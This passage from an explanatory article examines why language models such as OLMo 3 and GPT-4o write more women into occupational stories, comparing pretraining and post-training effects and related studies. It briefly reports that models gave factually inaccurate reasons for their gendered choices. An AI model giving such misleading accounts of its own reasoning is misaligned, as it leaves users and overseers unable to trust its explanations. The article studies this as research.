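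The prompt change is a less likely explanation because it applied to both genders. The gap also disappeared when the prompt left the gender to the model. Perhaps an assistant prompted with "a woman who is an engineer" tends to write about the obstacles women face in engineering, much as GPT-3.5 wrote about discrimination when a prompt described a businessman as gay. The study did not test this.

Differences between jobs were much larger than those between women and men. Teachers scored 2.15 standard deviations above mechanics on regard, which measures how favourably a text portrays someone. In the base model, women scored only 0.20 standard deviations above men.

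### What the example answers can explain

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the gender balance of OLMo 3's example answers does not account for the model's shift towards women. The collection has about 2.1 million pairs of prompts and answers, with 7.7% more feminine words than masculine ones (2,412,130 against 2,239,724). Where it mentions an occupation, the worker is usually a man. A model that copied these proportions would have shifted only slightly towards women, or even towards men in most jobs.

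That rules out the simplest kind of copying, but the example answers could still be responsible. The researchers judged the gender of workers from the users' prompts in the collection, and the model may have learned more from the answers. Totals for a whole collection can also hide a strong pattern in one kind of text. Suppose 10,000 of the answers are stories about workers, each with 16 feminine words and four masculine ones. These stories would make up under 0.5% of the collection but supply 120,000 of its 172,406 extra feminine words. The rest of the collection would be almost balanced, yet a model asked for a story about a worker might mainly follow the pattern in those 10,000.

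Preference training can push a model towards women even when all its text leans towards men. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, so its effect depends on the difference between the two. Thaler and colleagues found that this could have happened in the first OLMo. Its example answers associated occupations with men 61% of the time. In its preference data, the imbalance towards men was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%).

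OLMo 3 learned from a similar contrast between paired answers from a stronger and a weaker model, according to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). If the stronger model wrote about women more often, OLMo 3 could have learned to do so too, but nobody seems to have counted how often each model did.

To test whether the example answers raised women's share of main characters, researchers could swap the genders of half the main characters in the stories those answers contain, then repeat only that stage of training. This would take far less compute than repeating pretraining. If women's share hardly rose the second time, the stories caused the original increase.

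### Two base models that lean in opposite directions

OLMo 3 tended to make workers women even before post-training. Gadhia and colleagues chose some of their 15 jobs partly because the base model made most of the workers women although most US workers in those jobs are men, and this choice could exaggerate the tendency. But in a wider check of 84 jobs, the base model gave women a larger share than the US labour figures in nearly all of them. The first OLMo's base model, by contrast, gave women a smaller share than its training text did, and in most jobs that text already gave them a smaller share than they have in the workforce.

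The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

| | First OLMo | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma, which includes Reddit posts and old books | About 6 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, with scientific papers and code |
| Prompt | Short openings, such as "The plumber works" | A paragraph announcing a life story and the details to fill in, such as name, gender and ethnicity |
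| Measure of gender | Counts of gendered words, leaving out responses with words for both genders or neither | A language model's judgement from names, pronouns and descriptions |
| Jobs | 220 | 84 in the wider check, 15 in the main study |

The difference between the prompts alone might explain much of the conflict. "The plumber works" can begin a general statement about plumbers, which makes the generic "he" more likely. The OLMo 3 prompt asks for a particular person and explicitly mentions gender.

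The way gender is measured could also affect the results. A first-person story by a plumber called Sarah may contain no gendered words. Thaler and colleagues' method would discard that story, while the newer method would count the plumber as a woman. Among the OLMo 3 stories with a stated gender, 15.9% were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

There is also reason to expect a real difference between the models, because OLMo 3's base model had already learned from the kind of text that developers normally save for post-training. After the main pretraining, its developers added a stage called midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens. About 57% of these came from sources that *Olmo 3* labels as synthetic, mostly mathematics, code, questions and worked reasoning. These sources included 1.1 billion tokens of example answers made for an earlier assistant.

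Assistants could have had some influence even earlier. The developers scored web pages with a quality filter whose examples of good text included conversations with ChatGPT, and they repeated some of the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. The pages date from as late as December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so some were probably machine-written and could have passed on the assistants' lean towards women.

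That explanation is plausible but untested. The developers trained versions with and without the example answers and worked reasoning in midtraining, but compared only their abilities. Giving both versions the prompts about workers would show whether this material caused the lean. Researchers could settle the conflict between the studies by giving both base models both kinds of prompt and scoring all the results with both measures.

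OLMo 3's base model leans towards women before its official post-training begins, which also weakens an argument in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. That study suggests that post-training causes the surplus of women, because GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with no post-training, wrote about men in 82.0% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o and learned from older text.

### Children who like football

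The lean towards women also appears when a model guesses who wrote a sentence. For *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of schoolchildren, spelling mistakes included. In most pairs, one sentence fitted a stereotype of girls and the other a stereotype of boys. One child wants to be a nurse, for example, and the other a firefighter. The researchers asked three OpenAI models to imagine each writer's name, age and gender, ten times per sentence.

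GPT-3.5 went against the stereotype for 5% of the feminine sentences and 54% of the masculine ones. It made every future nurse and every future firefighter a girl. GPT-4o showed a smaller asymmetry, at about 3% and 25%, and made every future firefighter a boy.

Fulgu and Capraro suggest that developers have paid more attention to bringing women into male roles than to bringing men into female ones. But raising the odds of choosing a girl by the same factor for both kinds of sentence could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose a model would otherwise choose a girl for 80% of the feminine sentences and 20% of the masculine ones. Multiplying the odds by four gives 94% and 50%, close to GPT-3.5's results.

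One result does look like a deliberate attempt at diversity. When a child wrote that the teacher had asked the class to draw themselves, "so I drawed a boy", GPT-3.5 identified the writer as a girl nine times out of ten, and mentioned diversity in five of those answers. But a model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its answer. Kotek, Dockum and Sun found that models gave factually inaccurate reasons for their gendered choices.

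Fulgu and Capraro also asked GPT-4 to rate its agreement that harming someone would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Harassing a woman scored 1 in all 50 trials, while harassing a man averaged 3.34. In a longer scenario, a man's violence against a woman averaged 1.75 and a woman's violence against a man 6.40. Yet when asked to rank such acts by how wrong they were, GPT-4 made no distinction by gender.

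They attribute this to post-training because the gap was large for harassment and abuse, which are central to debates about gender equality, but not significant for torture. However, they didn't test a base model, and pretraining could have taught the same distinction, since news and forum posts also discuss the harassment of women far more than the torture of women. The idea that women need special protection is itself a traditional gender norm, so a result that favours women doesn't necessarily mean that a model no longer reflects such norms.

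### When later training outweighs pretraining

If a model's behaviour depends mostly on its later training, cleaning up the books, news and forum posts it first learned from may achieve little. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this with RoBERTa, a 2019 model first trained on novels, news and web pages. They trained it further to identify people's occupations, using more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Male surgeons were then 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to have their occupation identified correctly.

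The researchers then altered RoBERTa before this training. In some versions they added random noise to its word vectors, and in others they applied a method for removing gender associations from them. They also tried a version with no pretraining. The gaps between women and men barely changed. Across the 28 occupations, the gaps in the version without pretraining correlated at 0.93 with those in the ordinary version. The biographies alone must therefore be enough to produce most of the pattern.

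A regression supported this conclusion. A 10% increase in women's share of a job's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the classifier's success with women relative to men. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that measure.

When Steed and colleagues used biographies of equal numbers of women and men for each job, the gaps in the pretrained model, RoBERTa, stayed almost the same. Equal numbers don't change how the biographies describe women and men. The same balancing sometimes helped a model without pretraining, so what RoBERTa had already learned seems to have made the later correction less effective.

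The other test used about 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A classifier trained to detect abuse flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, and "gay" was among the worst affected words. Skipping pretraining reduced the typical bias a little but didn't help with "gay".

These results don't carry over easily to assistants. A classifier learns one narrow task from many labelled examples, while an assistant writes about all sorts of subjects that its post-training hardly covers, so it presumably relies much more on pretraining. Even for classifiers, the evidence is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on partisan news and Reddit posts changed how well it later detected hate speech.

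### How many carpenters should be women?

Whether the extra women are a mistake depends on what the correct number is. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* warns that overcorrection could misrepresent the workforce and create new stereotypes, but says the extra women might also challenge old ones. Gadhia and colleagues compare their results with US labour statistics but say models needn't match them. Thaler and colleagues score stereotypes by their distance from an even split.

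The argument for matching fictional characters to labour statistics is accuracy. If people form their idea of a job partly from stories, a model that makes most fictional mechanics women would mislead them. But the figures differ between countries and change over time, and some jobs don't fit any statistical category well. For "entrepreneur", Gadhia and colleagues had to use the US category "Managers, all other". Matching the statistics would also keep nearly all fictional carpenters male.

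Equal shares of men and women avoid this, but they don't suit every story. A story set on a building site in 1950 would be odd if half the workers were women.

Pushing the model towards women equally in every job can't achieve either target. In the earlier example, the base model made 0.6% of carpenters women. Raising that share to half would require multiplying the odds by about 167, and the same push would make 99.9% of secretaries women. Developers would have to correct each job separately, and make secretaries women less often.

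The remaining option is to leave the base model uncorrected so that developers don't impose their own views on what it writes. But the model already reflects their choices of text, filters and sampling settings. Without correction, OLMo 3's base model would still produce a higher share of women than the workforce has.

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its objections included the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

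The order covered what the government buys, not what companies offer the public, and it set no target for the gender of fictional characters in jobs such as carpentry. Its examples were images that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, which are matters of fact. It also barred developers from intentionally building in ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This rule would be hard to apply to OLMo 3, since nobody has shown whether its surplus of women was intended or came from machine-written text.

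A developer who wanted to be open about the choice could adapt Che and colleagues' method of choosing a character's pronoun before the rest of the story. The developer could set the probability of each pronoun for each job, using labour statistics or an even split, and publish the numbers.
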